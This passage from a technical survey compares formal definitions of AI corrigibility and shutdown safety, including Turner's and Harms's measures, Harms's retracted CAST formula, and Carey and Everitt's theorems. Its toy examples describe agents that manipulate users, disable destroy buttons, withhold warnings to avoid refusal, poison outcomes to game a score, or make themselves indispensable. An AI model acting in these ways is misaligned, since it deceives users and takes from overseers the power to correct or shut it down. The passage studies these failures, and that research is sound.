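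Nayebi also calls the five-part utility lexicographic, but its finite weights work only while the task reward stays within its bound, B. If the designers assume that B is 1 and a task turns out to be worth 30, the assistant will act without asking when it expects a refusal, because it loses at most 22 on the other goals by acting. With absolute priority, those goals would still come first, however valuable the task became.

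But absolute priority is hard to combine with uncertainty. If the top goal were to maximise the probability of a successful shutdown, a difference of one in a billion would settle the agent's choice regardless of the task, and almost any action might make such a difference. Nayebi's first utility avoids this problem because it depends only on the assistant's own move, so all the ways of waiting score exactly the same. Truthfulness is harder to rank this way because the assistant is rarely certain of what it says. If truthfulness had absolute priority over the task, the assistant that is 90% sure of the backup would never mention it, and neither would one that is 99.9% sure.

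## Can corrigibility be measured as human power over the agent?

In the second utility, Nayebi treats people's access to the off switch as a quantity to preserve. Alexander Turner and Max Harms define corrigibility itself as a quantity, so one agent can be more corrigible than another. Turner measures how much people can change what the agent will do later, while Harms measures how far people's actions bring about what they value.

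### Choosing the agent's later policy

In the game that Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, describes, a human and an AI each follow a policy, and their actions can change those policies. For example, the human might type a new policy for the AI into a terminal. Turner's measure uses mutual information, the number of bits one learns about one variable by learning another:

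corrigibility = max_p I(π_H(t) ; π_AI(n) | s, π_AI(t)).

Here π_H(t) is the human's policy now, π_AI(n) is the AI's policy at a later time n, and s is the present state of the world. The maximum is over all probability distributions p on the policies the human is mentally able to follow. If chance plays no part, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different policies the human can install in the AI by time n.

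In a simplified version of Turner's example, an AI is painting walls blue and the human can switch it to red at a terminal. The human can choose between two policies, so the score is 1 bit. If the AI disables the terminal, only one policy is possible and the score is 0. If the AI manipulates the human so that half of all attempts to switch it fail, the score is about 0.32 bits. This score is a maximum, reached when the human attempts the switch 40% of the time. The AI then paints red 20% of the time, which gives 0.72 bits of uncertainty about its final policy, but 0.40 of those bits come from the manipulation rather than the human's choice.

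Turner's measure concerns changes to an agent's policy, and an agent doesn't change its policy by following orders. A chatbot that always stops on request has a single policy, "stop on request", so it scores 0 unless people can also rewrite that policy. The measure therefore covers people's ability to alter the agent, which shutdown instructability leaves out, but not the agent's obedience.

It also counts the options people have regardless of their value. Turner acknowledges that an AI that adopts the opposite of the policy the human specifies can score as high as one that adopts the specified policy. An AI that kills the human just before changing its policy as instructed can score as high too. A reader of the post imagines 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. A free choice among only the bad policies would score about 166 bits, compared with about 100 for a free choice among the good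 ones.

In *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, the pseudonymous reader tailcalled asked what an AI would do if it tried to maximise this score. It could let people adjust how it would react to situations that never arise. Ten independent yes-or-no settings of this kind are worth 10 bits, however little they matter. The formula also takes a maximum over all human policies, including those nobody would follow, so an AI that offers to do anything for a person who first enters its "eternal torture chamber" would be highly corrigible by this definition.

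Turner replied that the post proposes a measurement, not a solution, and had already warned that a capable AI could not safely optimise the score. This answers the worry about incentives. But an AI with a torture chamber would get a high score even if nobody had designed it to seek that, so the score is also an unreliable description of corrigibility. One suggested fix was to give more weight to policies that people can easily find and install, and to changes they might want, which would bring human values into the measure.

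### Linking values, actions and outcomes

Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does bring values in. Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, argues that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, a plan he calls Corrigibility as Singular Target. He also proposed a formal measure, which starts from the power of the principal. People have power over some part of the world, on this account, if their values guide their actions and their actions bring about what they value. In a given environment x,

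power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)],

where v and v′ are two sets of values drawn independently from a fixed distribution Q, and

- a is an action that a principal with values v would take, and d is the outcome if the principal takes a but really has values v′;
- a′ is an action that a principal with values v′ would take, and d′ is the outcome if the principal takes a′ and really has values v′.

Both terms use v to score the outcome, so power is how much higher the outcome scores when the principal's action expresses v than when it expresses unrelated values.

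Suppose an agent makes drinks and the principal can order tea or coffee. Q gives equal weight to two sets of values. In one, tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, and in the other these values are reversed. The principal normally orders the drink they value, and their face also shows which drink that is.

| What the agent does | First term | Second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves what the principal orders | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
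| Always serves tea | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pressures the principal into ordering tea, then serves it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ignores the order and goes by the face | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent that chooses by reading the principal's face always serves the right drink, but the principal has no power over it because ordering a drink doesn't change what the agent serves. Harms intended this result, which distinguishes his measure from the off-switch game, where the agent can ignore the human's instructions once it knows what the human wants.

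Q has to stay fixed because, if it followed the principal's actual values, an agent could often raise the score by making those values more random. Harms suggests a Q that favours simple values.

The full measure compares the agent's policy π with a null policy π₀, under which it does nothing:

corrigibility(π) = (expected power under π − expected power under π₀) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

P(V | π) is the probability distribution of the principal's actual values V if the agent follows π. The function sim equals 1 if this distribution is the same as under the null policy, and falls towards 0 as the two distributions become more different. If no drink gets made under the null policy, the principal's power under that policy is 0, and the agent that serves what the principal orders scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

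Harms applied the measure to the shutdown problem. An agent that is nearly certain the principal wants it off still waits for the request, because stopping early would leave it unable to respond to any other order. It shuts down when the request comes. This works for a single request, but over many time steps, an agent that maximises the average score may refuse to stop, because stopping would deprive the principal's future selves of a powerful servant. Harms therefore preferred to put most of the weight on the present moment.

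### The penalty for changing values

Harms added the similarity factor because power alone gives an agent no reason to avoid brainwashing the principal. One form he suggests is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the principal is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee under the null policy, but 90% likely to prefer coffee after talking to the agent. The factor is 0.69, which lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.35.

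The factor is the same whether the agent brainwashed the principal or truthfully answered a question about caffeine. Harms conceded that it discourages even harmless conversations, such as one about the history of philosophy. The factor could also lead the agent to brainwash people into forgetting what they had learned from the agent.

Readers also objected that the penalty stops an agent from protecting its principal against other manipulators. Suppose a propagandist would make the principal 90% likely to prefer coffee unless the agent intervened. If the agent blocks the propagandist, the probability stays at 50%. This differs from the probability under the null policy, so the penalty factor is 0.6. The agent scores 0.3 for protecting the principal and 0.5 for standing by. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, because the agent could not even provide general tools that the principal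 might use for self-defence. In the extreme, it might do the manipulating itself, on behalf of whoever would have done it in the agent's absence.

He narrowed the comparison by imagining an agent that freezes for one minute, rather than one that never acts. A minute's inaction hardly affects anyone's values, so the agent could build the principal a fortress on request. But the narrower comparison also allows slow manipulation. If the agent shifts the probability of preferring coffee by a tenth of a percentage point each minute, every factor stays above 0.99999, and the probability rises from 50% to 90% in 400 minutes.

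Another reader suggested that each instruction should permit an ordinary amount of influence, so that a request to be taught philosophy would let the agent influence the person about as much as such teaching usually does. Harms found this promising but worried that the agent might use the permitted influence to make a deal with a propagandist. He also admitted that the agent needs at least a rough model of human values to know what it should leave alone. Designers don't have to supply that model in advance, but if they don't, the agent's restraint depends on the model it learns.

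### Why the measure rewards ruin

Harms withdrew the measure in November 2025, 17 months after publishing it. The overview in *0. CAST* now carries a note that the formalism "failed catastrophically". It failed because the formula subtracts its second term, so an agent can raise its score by minimizing that term. This means making the world bad whenever people act on their real values.

The drinks example can show this if we add a poisoned drink worth −10 on both sets of values. The agent compares the order with the principal's face, then serves the order if they disagree and the poisoned drink if they agree.

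1. In the first term, the order expresses v and the face shows v′. They agree half the time, so the average is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 1 = −4.5.
2. In the second term, the order and the face both express v′. They always agree, so the average is −10.
3. Power is −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5, compared with 0.5 for the agent that simply serves the order.

People's orders normally match their values, so this agent poisons nearly everyone. It obeys only in the imaginary cases where somebody acts on values they don't have. If the worst available outcome is worth −r, the score is 0.5 + 0.5r, so an agent that can do more damage scores higher for doing it. Harms concluded that, at full scale, such an agent would make itself incorrigible and turn as much of the universe as it could into something terrible by most possible values. The similarity factor doesn't prevent this, because the agent can leave everybody's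 values unchanged.

The compensation formula had a similar fault because it also subtracted a utility. Harms now advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything meant to represent human values. None of the researchers who read his work had reported the problem, though he notes that few people had examined the mathematics.

Harms considered two repairs. The first drops the second term. The obedient agent then scores 1 and the poisoner scores −4.5. But an agent with ambiguous orders would do whatever suits the most common values in Q. If most values favour gathering resources, it might gather them until somebody clarified its orders.

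The second repair draws a third set of values, v*, and uses it for the face in the second term. The order and the face then agree only half the time in both terms. The obedient agent still scores 0.5, and the poisoner now scores 0.25. But if the agent can make tea that tea drinkers value at 1 and coffee drinkers at −10, and coffee with those values reversed, it can serve these drinks to order and score 1 − (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10)) = 5.5. In 2024, Harms noticed this incentive to spite other values and found it somewhat worrying. He now recommends keeping the formalism only as a cautionary tale.

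### Power over the world and power over the agent

A more recent measure avoids subtracting anybody's values. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power by the range of goals they could attain:

power = log₂ Σ_g C_g².

C_g is the probability that the person attains goal g if they pursue it, discounted for delay. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable control. Unlike Turner's measure, this one can also account for people's mistakes. A robot that tries to raise long-term human power will sometimes ask people to confirm an order. In one of the paper's examples, where people choose wrongly 10% of the time, the robot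 waits until it has heard the order twice.

But a useful robot is itself a source of human power, so it has a reason to keep itself running. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings of the model, the robot disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press the buttons too often or its help is too valuable to them. The robot therefore becomes harder to stop as it becomes more useful, so an agent can give people great power over the world while leaving them little power over the agent itself. Heitzig and Potham describe the resulting behaviour as corrigible and also list self-protection among its likely features.

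### What Harms still defends

Harms had never wanted developers to train an AI on his formula. In 2024 he already thought carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour would be a better guide. He still holds that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, because any other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. He also thinks corrigibility is simpler to convey than human values, and that developers who nearly achieve it might be able to repair the result.

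In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Harms illustrates the last point with an agent that cares 99% about corrigibility and 1% about paperclips. Sabotaging its developers' repairs would further its paperclip goal but conflict with corrigibility, so it might help with the repairs instead. When asked which goal would determine the agent's behavior, Harms said that nobody knows and that the plan is extremely dangerous. As with Nayebi's weights, a small weight on paperclips can still decide the agent's choice if escaping would produce enough of them.

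Jeremy Gillen argues in Shapira's *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025) that finding and patching failures one by one is a poor way to engineer corrigibility. Harms accepted much of this in his retraction. An agent that behaves almost corrigibly may need a completely different design to become fully corrigible. Developers may also remove every failure they can see without removing the underlying cause.

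Harms would prefer that nobody build a superintelligent AI yet, but considers corrigibility the least bad target for those who try. Without the formula, this position depends on corrigibility being a single idea that people can recognise in examples. He told 80,000 Hours that if thoughtful people disagreed widely about what a corrigible agent would do, he would count that as evidence against the idea.

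## Which definitions imply which?

Most proofs that one definition of corrigibility does or doesn't imply another come from Carey and Everitt, who state several definitions in the same causal model. The definitions outside that model describe goals, preferences or learning rules, and few theorems connect them.

Because shutdown instructability needs somebody who is there to ask, Carey and Everitt define another route to control, shutdown alignment, in which the agent shuts down whenever that is better for the human, whether or not anyone has asked. As before, let x be everything the human's request can depend on. A policy π is shutdown aligned if, for every x that has a positive probability,

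E^π[U | x] < E^π[U_{S=0} | x] implies P^π(S = 0 | x) = 1.

This definition uses the same comparison as vigilance but requires the agent to act on it. If stopping is better, the agent must stop with probability 1. It may also stop when it doesn't need to.

### What alignment amounts to

An aligned policy never actually meets the condition's "if" clause. Suppose it did for some x. The agent would then be certain to stop, so forcing it to stop would change nothing and the two expectations would be equal. But the clause requires one to be smaller. A policy is therefore aligned exactly when

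E^π[U | x] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0} | x] for every x with positive probability.

That is, in every situation the human can distinguish, they do at least as well as they would with a shutdown. Carey and Everitt don't put it this way, but it follows from their definition and makes the other relations easier to see.

Vigilance requires the human to ask for a shutdown only when continuing is worse. With an aligned agent it never is, so every human counts as vigilant, including one who has fallen asleep. In the other direction, if a vigilant human asks whenever shutdown is better and an obedient agent always complies, no situation remains in which shutdown would have been better. The policy is then aligned. It follows that

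obedience + vigilance = obedience + alignment.

Shutdown instructability is therefore equivalent to obedience, alignment and caution together. The same argument works for weak instructability, except that it requires obedience only to requests people actually make.

Without obedience, vigilance does not imply alignment. The chatbot that never manipulates anyone and always continues the conversation has vigilant users, because those who would be better off leaving ask to leave. But it ignores their requests, so it is not aligned.

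### The map

The table lists the main relations among these definitions. "Non-obstruction" here means that, after any change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance, the human does at least as well as they would with a shutdown.

| Starting from | Does this follow? | Answer | Reason or counterexample | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructability | Shutdown alignment | Yes | The human asks when shutdown is better, and the agent stops | Carey and Everitt |
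| Obedience and alignment | Vigilance | Yes | Continuing is never worse than stopping | Follows from the definitions |
| Alignment and caution | Net benefit | Yes | The human does at least as well as with shutdown, which is worth at least 0 | Carey and Everitt |
| Alignment alone | Net benefit | No | The chatbot that holds a writer's only manuscripts | Follows from the definitions |
| Net benefit | Alignment | No | The chatbot that always continues | Follows from the definitions |
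| Alignment | Obedience | No | The chatbot that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask | Carey and Everitt |
| Alignment and four further conditions | Weak instructability | Yes, but perhaps only if nobody ever asks | See below | Carey and Everitt |
| Obedience and vigilance | Non-obstruction | Yes, and the reverse | See below | Carey and Everitt |
| Alignment | Non-obstruction | No | The same manipulative chatbot, with users who want it to obey them | Carey and Everitt |
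| Non-obstruction | Net benefit | No | The chatbot that holds the manuscripts | Follows from the definitions |

The second half of the proof for instructability shows that alignment and caution together imply net benefit. The manuscript example shows why caution is necessary. The chatbot harms the writer but is still aligned, because losing the manuscripts would be worse for the writer than continuing.

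### When does alignment lead to obedience?

An agent that knows when to stop might have no use for instructions. But if it is unsure what the human wants, following instructions may be the only way for it to stop at the right times. Carey and Everitt turn this idea into a theorem, which says that an aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable under four conditions:

- The agent does not shut down every time.
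- Its final decision settles whether it shuts down.
- It is uncertain about the human's values. More exactly, if there is any chance that the human asks for a shutdown or fails to be vigilant, then whatever the agent observes leaves some chance that shutdown is better.
- It is cautious.

The proof is by contraposition. Suppose the policy sometimes ignores a request or leaves the human not vigilant. By the uncertainty condition, every observation the agent can make then leaves some chance that shutdown is better. The agent doesn't always shut down, so it continues after at least one of these observations. It therefore sometimes continues when it should have stopped, so it isn't aligned.

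The uncertainty condition is hard to satisfy, however, if "better" means the same as in the definition of alignment. Under an aligned policy, there is no chance that a shutdown would leave the human better off than they actually are, so the condition can hold only if there is no chance that the human asks for one. The theorem's conclusion is still true, since an agent that nobody asks to stop disobeys no actual request, but it doesn't explain why an uncertain agent would obey. The theorem doesn't cover even the respect-obey chatbot, which never manipulates users and stops when they ask. Half of its users ask it to stop, and none of them would gain from forcing it to, because it already does.

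This problem arises if the whole condition is read under one policy. Carey and Everitt leave the policy out of their notation for these expectations, so they may have intended another reading. Their proof also refers to the request a vigilant human would make, but their definition of alignment does not include that request.

A small change gives a result closer to the original idea. A shutdown is warranted if continuing from that point would be worse for the human than stopping, regardless of what the agent will actually do. Suppose the agent always stops when a shutdown is warranted, and that whenever someone has asked it to stop, its observations leave some chance that a shutdown is warranted. The agent makes the same decision in all the cases it can't tell apart, so it has to stop at every request.

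This argument doesn't apply to the manipulate-invert chatbot, which gets its users to ask for the opposite of what they want and then does the opposite of what they ask, because it has no such doubt. When a user says "stop", it knows that they want to stay. An agent can be aligned and still disobey only when it is sure that the person asking is mistaken or doesn't mean what they say.

### What if the human had wanted something else?

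In 2020 Alexander Turner suggested that people want agents to be corrigible because a corrigible agent would not obstruct them, whatever their values turned out to be. Michael Dennis commented that corrigibility might be the only way to avoid such obstruction. Carey and Everitt formalise both conjectures and prove a version of them.

Their test for non-obstruction is that

E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}]

still holds after every change on a stated list, while the agent's policy stays as it was. If a user stops enjoying the chatbot, for example, the change would cover both their new dislike and the requests they now make.

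No useful agent can be non-obstructive under every possible change in the human. Suppose a user comes to dislike the conversation but is too polite to say so. An obedient chatbot would carry on, leaving the user worse off than if it had shut down. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the human stays vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive under all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

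One direction has a short proof. Obedience concerns what the agent does when something outside sets the request to "stop", so it doesn't depend on the human's values or on when they would have asked. An obedient agent therefore stays obedient after the change, and the human stays vigilant by assumption. The first part of the net-benefit proof then applies to the new human as it did to the old one.

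For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take a policy that lacks one of the two properties and construct a change that makes it fail. Suppose first that the human is not always vigilant. Nine in ten conversations are worth 1 to a user, and the tenth is worth −1, but the user doesn't ask the chatbot to stop. The average is 0.8, so the chatbot passes the test. Now suppose each conversation that should have been stopped is worth −20 instead. The average becomes 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, which is worse than the 0 from a shutdown, so the chatbot fails. The user is vigilant in the same cases as before, so the change is on the list.

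Suppose instead that the human is vigilant but the agent is disobedient. A user enjoys every conversation and never asks the chatbot to stop, though it would ignore them if they did. The change makes the user ask in one conversation out of ten and gives each conversation with an ignored request a utility of −20. The average utility is again −1.1. The theorem therefore requires obedience even to requests that nobody currently makes. If the human's utility could change but their rule for making requests could not, obedience to actual requests would be enough for non-obstruction.

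Carey and Everitt require the human to do at least as well as with a shutdown. If they required the human to do strictly better, they would exclude a chatbot that is always off, because the human does exactly as well with it as with a shutdown. The theorem would then be false, because that chatbot is obedient and every human is vigilant with it.

Alignment does not guarantee non-obstruction. The manipulate-invert chatbot is a counterexample if users no longer care about the conversation but want the chatbot to obey them. A conversation that continues is then worth 1 to a user who said "continue" and −1 to a user who said "stop". Half of the users say "stop" and the chatbot continues, which is worth −1. The other half say "continue" and it stops, which is worth 0. The average is −1/2, so shutting the chatbot down would have been better. Carey and Everitt give the average as −1, which doesn't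 fit the payoffs in their chatbot model, but the conclusion is the same.

The theorem supports Turner's and Dennis's conjectures only in part. Obedience and vigilance are the only way to be non-obstructive if the list contains every change that preserves vigilance, including changes that make ignoring a single request arbitrarily harmful. With a shorter list, other policies can pass. For example, the chatbot that always continues passes if the list contains only its present users, whose gains and losses cancel out. The theorem also excludes people who change their minds but fail to act on it, who are among those an overseer would worry about. It does not cover caution either, so a non-obstructive agent can still make itself indispensable.

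### Which methods produce these properties?

Carey and Everitt also compare four ways of designing an agent: the two indifference schemes, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and their own algorithm, which optimises the task subject to the three conditions.

| Method | What it yields | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak shutdown instructability | Pursuing the task as if no request will come leaves the human vigilant and the agent able to obey. Both instructions are always possible, and every policy is cautious. |
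| Causal indifference | Shutdown instructability | The policies it ranks highest ensure vigilance and are cautious. Some obedient policy exists. |
| CIRL | Shutdown alignment | The agent knows the human's values and everything they have observed, and it controls its own shutdown. The human never asks for a shutdown they don't need. |
| Constrained optimisation | Shutdown instructability | Some policy meets all three conditions, and the agent can tell which ones do. |

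For both indifference schemes, the proofs derive obedience from a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, but they assume vigilance.

The CIRL result depends on the agent's knowledge. An agent that knows all this can compare stopping with continuing in each situation the human might be in. Since it maximises the human's utility, it never continues where stopping would be better. This is enough for alignment if the agent's final decision affects the human only by determining whether it stops. If we also assume that people make no unneeded requests, so that they ask the agent to stop only when stopping is better, such an agent will also obey every request.

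Carey and Everitt suggest that their theorem about uncertain agents explains how CIRL can lead to instructability. But the two results are hard to combine, because they make opposite assumptions about whether the agent knows the human's values.

In the original off-switch game, an agent that waits is shutdown instructable because a rational human who knows the value of the agent's action blocks it if it is harmful, the rules ensure that the agent stops, and a shutdown is worth 0. This can change when the human knows something that the agent doesn't. In the earlier example of an assistant that deletes files, the policy that is best on average runs legacy code without asking, which loses 1 if the system is version 2.0. A user who can see that it is version 2.0 would do better with the assistant off, so this policy is not aligned.

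#### A case that defeats both kinds of indifference

In a counterexample from Carey and Everitt, mentioned earlier, an agent manipulates its operator under both kinds of indifference. Half of the users value a conversation at 1 and the other half at −3. If the agent doesn't manipulate them, they all ask for what they want. If it does, half of those who want to leave fail to ask. The agent's task utility is 1 for continuing, plus a small bonus for manipulating, here set to 0.1.

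An agent with the compensation formula looks only at the cases without a request, where manipulation yields 1.1 and leaving people alone yields 1. A causally indifferent agent gets the same two values when it sets the instruction to "continue", and 0 for shutting down when it sets the instruction to "stop". Both agents manipulate users and then obey them. The human's expected utility is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25,

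compared with 0.5 if the agent had left them alone. A bonus of 0.1 to the agent has cost the human 0.75. The policy is obedient and cautious, but a quarter of the users needed to ask for a shutdown and didn't. (The published formula for the payoffs is S(3L − 4), which would make every conversation harmful. S(4L − 3) fits the description of the example and gives the published result of −1/4.)

#### A case that defeats CIRL

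The other counterexample concerns an agent that wants the right thing but is wrong about how people respond to it. Suppose a household robot can switch off, play music or read aloud, and its user is equally likely to want each of these. Running is worth 1 if the robot does what the user wants and −1 if it does something else. Switching off is worth 0. The robot can also flatter the user, who enjoys it, and this adds 0.5 whenever the robot runs. But flattery confuses the user, who then asks for the next option on the list instead of the one they want. The list wraps around, so a user who wants reading says "off".

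If the robot understands this, it can flatter the user and correct for the confusion. The user then gets 1.5 in two cases out of three and 0 in the other, which averages to 1. A robot that follows orders without flattering gets the user 2/3, so a CIRL robot that is sure of its model flatters.

Now suppose that flattery really makes people ask for the previous item on the list. The robot's correction then makes things worse:

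| What the user wants | What they say | What the robot does | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | "Read" | Plays music | −0.5 |
| Music | "Off" | Reads aloud | −0.5 |
| Reading | "Music" | Switches off | 0 |

The average is −1/3, which is worse than switching the robot off. The robot takes this risk if it is more than 75% confident in its model. The obedient robot that doesn't flatter yields 2/3 in both cases because it doesn't rely on a theory of how flattery affects people.

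Carey and Everitt's diagram sets the bonus for manipulation at 1, which would raise the loss to exactly 0, so the example needs a smaller bonus. They also state that the human stays vigilant in both models, but this is false with the smaller bonus, because the user who wants the robot off says "read". The robot is still disobedient, because it reads to a user who has said "off". By the non-obstruction theorem, it is therefore obstructive under some change that preserves vigilance, even if its model is correct.

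### Can a corrigible agent leave people worse off?

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent in a single round of the off-switch game, so an agent can have either one without the other. This result may seem to contradict the theorem that shutdown instructability brings net benefit.

In the first half of the proof, the assistant's action is always worth −2 to the human, and a shutdown is worth −1. The assistant asks for permission, tells the truth and has no measured side effects, so it meets the requirements from Soares and colleagues that apply within one round. But the human always agrees to the action and gets −2. In the second half, the action is always worth a small positive amount. The assistant disables the off switch and acts without asking, so the human benefits even though the assistant is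 not corrigible.

Neither case is a counterexample to the net-benefit theorem. Nayebi's corrigibility is a property of the assistant alone, whereas instructability also requires a vigilant human and a harmless shutdown. The first example has neither. A vigilant human would refuse and get −1, because the shutdown does harm. If shutdown were worth 0 but the human still always agreed, they would get −2. The result reaches 0 only if the human is vigilant and the shutdown is harmless. The second example shows only that a beneficial agent need not be corrigible, which is consistent with the theorem.

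Nayebi restores the link by assuming a vigilant human and a harmless shutdown, which makes the assistant with five ranked utilities shutdown instructable.

This conclusion doesn't carry over directly to Nayebi's game with many rounds, because "net benefit" is defined differently there, as the human's total utility minus the utility of an immediate shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* presents this as a generalisation of the earlier definition, but with a single round the two agree only if shutdown is worth 0 on average. If an immediate shutdown is worth −1 and the assistant's policy is worth −0.5, the human has a net benefit of 0.5 by the new definition and none by the earlier one.

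### Where no theorem connects the definitions

Outside Carey and Everitt's model, counterexamples are easier to find than implications. Thornley's three conditions come closest to their definition. Together with a vigilant human and caution, they imply instructability almost by definition, provided that shutting down on request includes stopping any agents that the agent has created. The three conditions alone don't imply it, because an agent can meet them even if its user never asks it to shut down. Instructability doesn't imply the three conditions either, because the chatbot that always stops is instructable but doesn't pursue any goal competently.

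For the remaining pairs, cases from the earlier sections rule out some implications, while other questions have no proved answer.

| Pair | What the known cases rule out | What nobody has proved |
|---|---|---|
| Thornley's neutrality and obedience | A neutral agent may resist shutdown when resisting costs it nothing | Whether it is obedient when resisting always has a cost |
| Hudson's corrigible goals and instructability | An agent with a corrigible goal may have no reason to keep people informed | Whether every instructable policy could come from a corrigible goal |
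| Hudson's corrigible goals and neutrality | Nothing so far | Whether either implies the other |
| Safe interruptibility and obedience | The guarantee relies on some interruptions having no effect | Whether a safely interruptible agent becomes obedient as such interruptions grow rare |
| Turner's measure of policy change and obedience | A chatbot that always stops on request scores 0 if nobody can rewrite it, and an AI that adopts the opposite of the specified policy can score as high as a faithful one | Whether a high score implies obedience once the measure counts only faithful changes |
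| Heitzig and Potham's human power and non-obstruction | A robot that increases human power may disable the button that destroys it | Whether non-obstruction and usefulness together guarantee some minimum of power |

Hudson's agent and the neutral agent are good candidates for a theorem relating their definitions, since both choose their actions as if they couldn't affect whether a shutdown happens. A proof would have to relate a goal that scores each step to preferences over whole trajectories. It would also have to account for a difference in how the agents treat evidence, since the neutral agent conditions on how long it will run and Hudson's agent does not.

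Non-obstruction does not imply that an agent adds to human power, although both definitions consider what people could achieve if they wanted different things. Non-obstruction compares the result only with what would happen if the agent were shut down, so an agent that is always off obstructs nobody but adds nothing to anyone's power.

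## Which useless or harmful agents satisfy the definitions?

Some degenerate agents show a fault in only one scheme, such as the compensated agent that never repairs its button, or the poisoner that scores well on Harms's measure. Five others are worth checking against several definitions, because an agent that one definition excludes often satisfies another. This section compares the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set in 2015, Thornley's three conditions, shutdown instructability and Nayebi's ranked utilities.

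### The agent that is always off

An agent that stops as soon as somebody starts it is trivially obedient and gives its user nothing to be vigilant about, so only caution can exclude it. The always-off chatbot satisfies caution because being off is worth 0. But an always-off agent can fail caution if it has replaced something people need. Carey and Everitt mention a system in charge of an electricity network, where switching off directly may be dangerous. If an always-off agent is the network's only controller and a blackout is worth −100, then E[U_{S=0}] = −100 and the agent fails caution.

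An agent that acts can also satisfy the definitions without being useful. Carey and Everitt note that a human who always requests shutdown counts as vigilant, however little they know. A chatbot can therefore frighten every user into asking it to stop, and then obey. If the fright doesn't lower the user's utility, the chatbot passes all three conditions while achieving nothing. If it does, the loss remains after the shutdown and the chatbot fails caution.

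The fifth of the 2015 requirements excludes the always-off agent, because it requires an agent to maximise its normal utility unless somebody presses the button. Thornley's third condition, that the agent otherwise pursues its goals competently, has the same purpose. But an agent whose only goal is to sit idle meets this condition perfectly, so the condition excludes useless agents only if "goals" means goals that somebody has a use for. Nayebi's utilities penalise deference, which rules out an assistant that switches itself off.

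Nayebi's definition for many rounds excludes self-shutdown too, but it may admit an agent that stays on and does nothing. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, each action moves a "control meter" towards complete loss of human control, by an amount that the designers choose. A corrigible agent never takes an action that raises the expected reading more than doing nothing would. Suppose that doing nothing adds 0 and writing a file adds 0.001. The agent may not write the file, or even ask to write it if there is any chance that the human will agree. If every useful action carries some extra risk, the agent can only stay idle. The requirement to maximise task performance doesn't help, because it applies only within these limits. Designers could rate useful actions as no riskier than idleness, but the meter would then no longer measure the risk of those actions.

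### The silent agent

An assistant that sends nothing gets the full +1 on Nayebi's truthfulness utility, because it has sent no false sentence. The proof of the single-round theorem uses this to replace each lie with either a true sentence or an empty message. But the proof that corrigibility and net benefit are independent treats an agent's silence as a failure to provide truthful information, even though the formula gives that silence +1. The conclusion still stands because that agent also disables its switch and acts without asking.

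Nayebi recognises that a true message can omit crucial information and relies on the low-impact utility to limit the damage. This covers only the effects that the designers chose to measure. In an invented example, an assistant asks to clear a disk, and its task reward is 1 if the human agrees and 0 if they refuse. Clearing the disk also deletes a colleague's photographs, which neither the task reward nor the impact measures take into account. The human would refuse if they knew. With the example weights, the assistant's options score as follows:

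| What the assistant adds to its request | Deference | Truthfulness | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| "This will delete photographs" | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| "This will not delete any photographs" | 7 | −4 | 1 | 4 |

The weights deter the lie but favour silence. In the theorem's last step, the assistant picks whichever permitted message has the highest expected task reward, given how the human will respond. Here it keeps quiet to avoid a refusal, which in this game is a shutdown. That looks like the incentive to prevent shutdown that the second of the 2015 requirements forbids. Nayebi's utility for that requirement measures whether the switch still works, not whether the assistant has influenced the decision to use it.

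Whether the silent assistant satisfies shutdown instructability depends on the stakes. Suppose that clearing a disk is worth 1 to the user, that one disk in ten holds photographs, and that the user can't see which. If losing photographs has a value of −5, agreeing to clear a disk is worth 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average. A user who agrees blindly is then vigilant, and the assistant passes. If losing them has a value of −50, agreeing is worth −4 on average, so the same user is not vigilant and the assistant fails. Rewarding the assistant for each true sentence would not fix this, because it could hide the warning among a thousand trivial truths.

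### The indispensable agent

The chatbot that holds a writer's only manuscripts meets every condition of shutdown instructability except caution. The other definitions have no equivalent condition. The 2015 requirements and Thornley's conditions exclude a chatbot that collects manuscripts to discourage shutdown, but not one that stores them because writers find it convenient, even though leaving would be just as hard for those writers. Nayebi's utilities exclude such a chatbot only if one of the impact measures captures people's dependence on it.

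However, requiring caution also excludes indispensable agents that people are glad to have. Suppose an agent manages a hospital's drug supply, and keeping it running is worth 10 compared with the old system. After several years, the staff who knew the old system have left, so shutting the agent down is worth −5. The agent has deceived nobody and obeys every request, but it is no longer cautious. To remain cautious, it would have to keep the staff trained or the old system ready, and its designers would have to treat this as part of its job. People tend to rely more on an agent the more useful it is, so this work is likely to grow with the agent's usefulness.

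### The agent that cures a disease and manipulates its user

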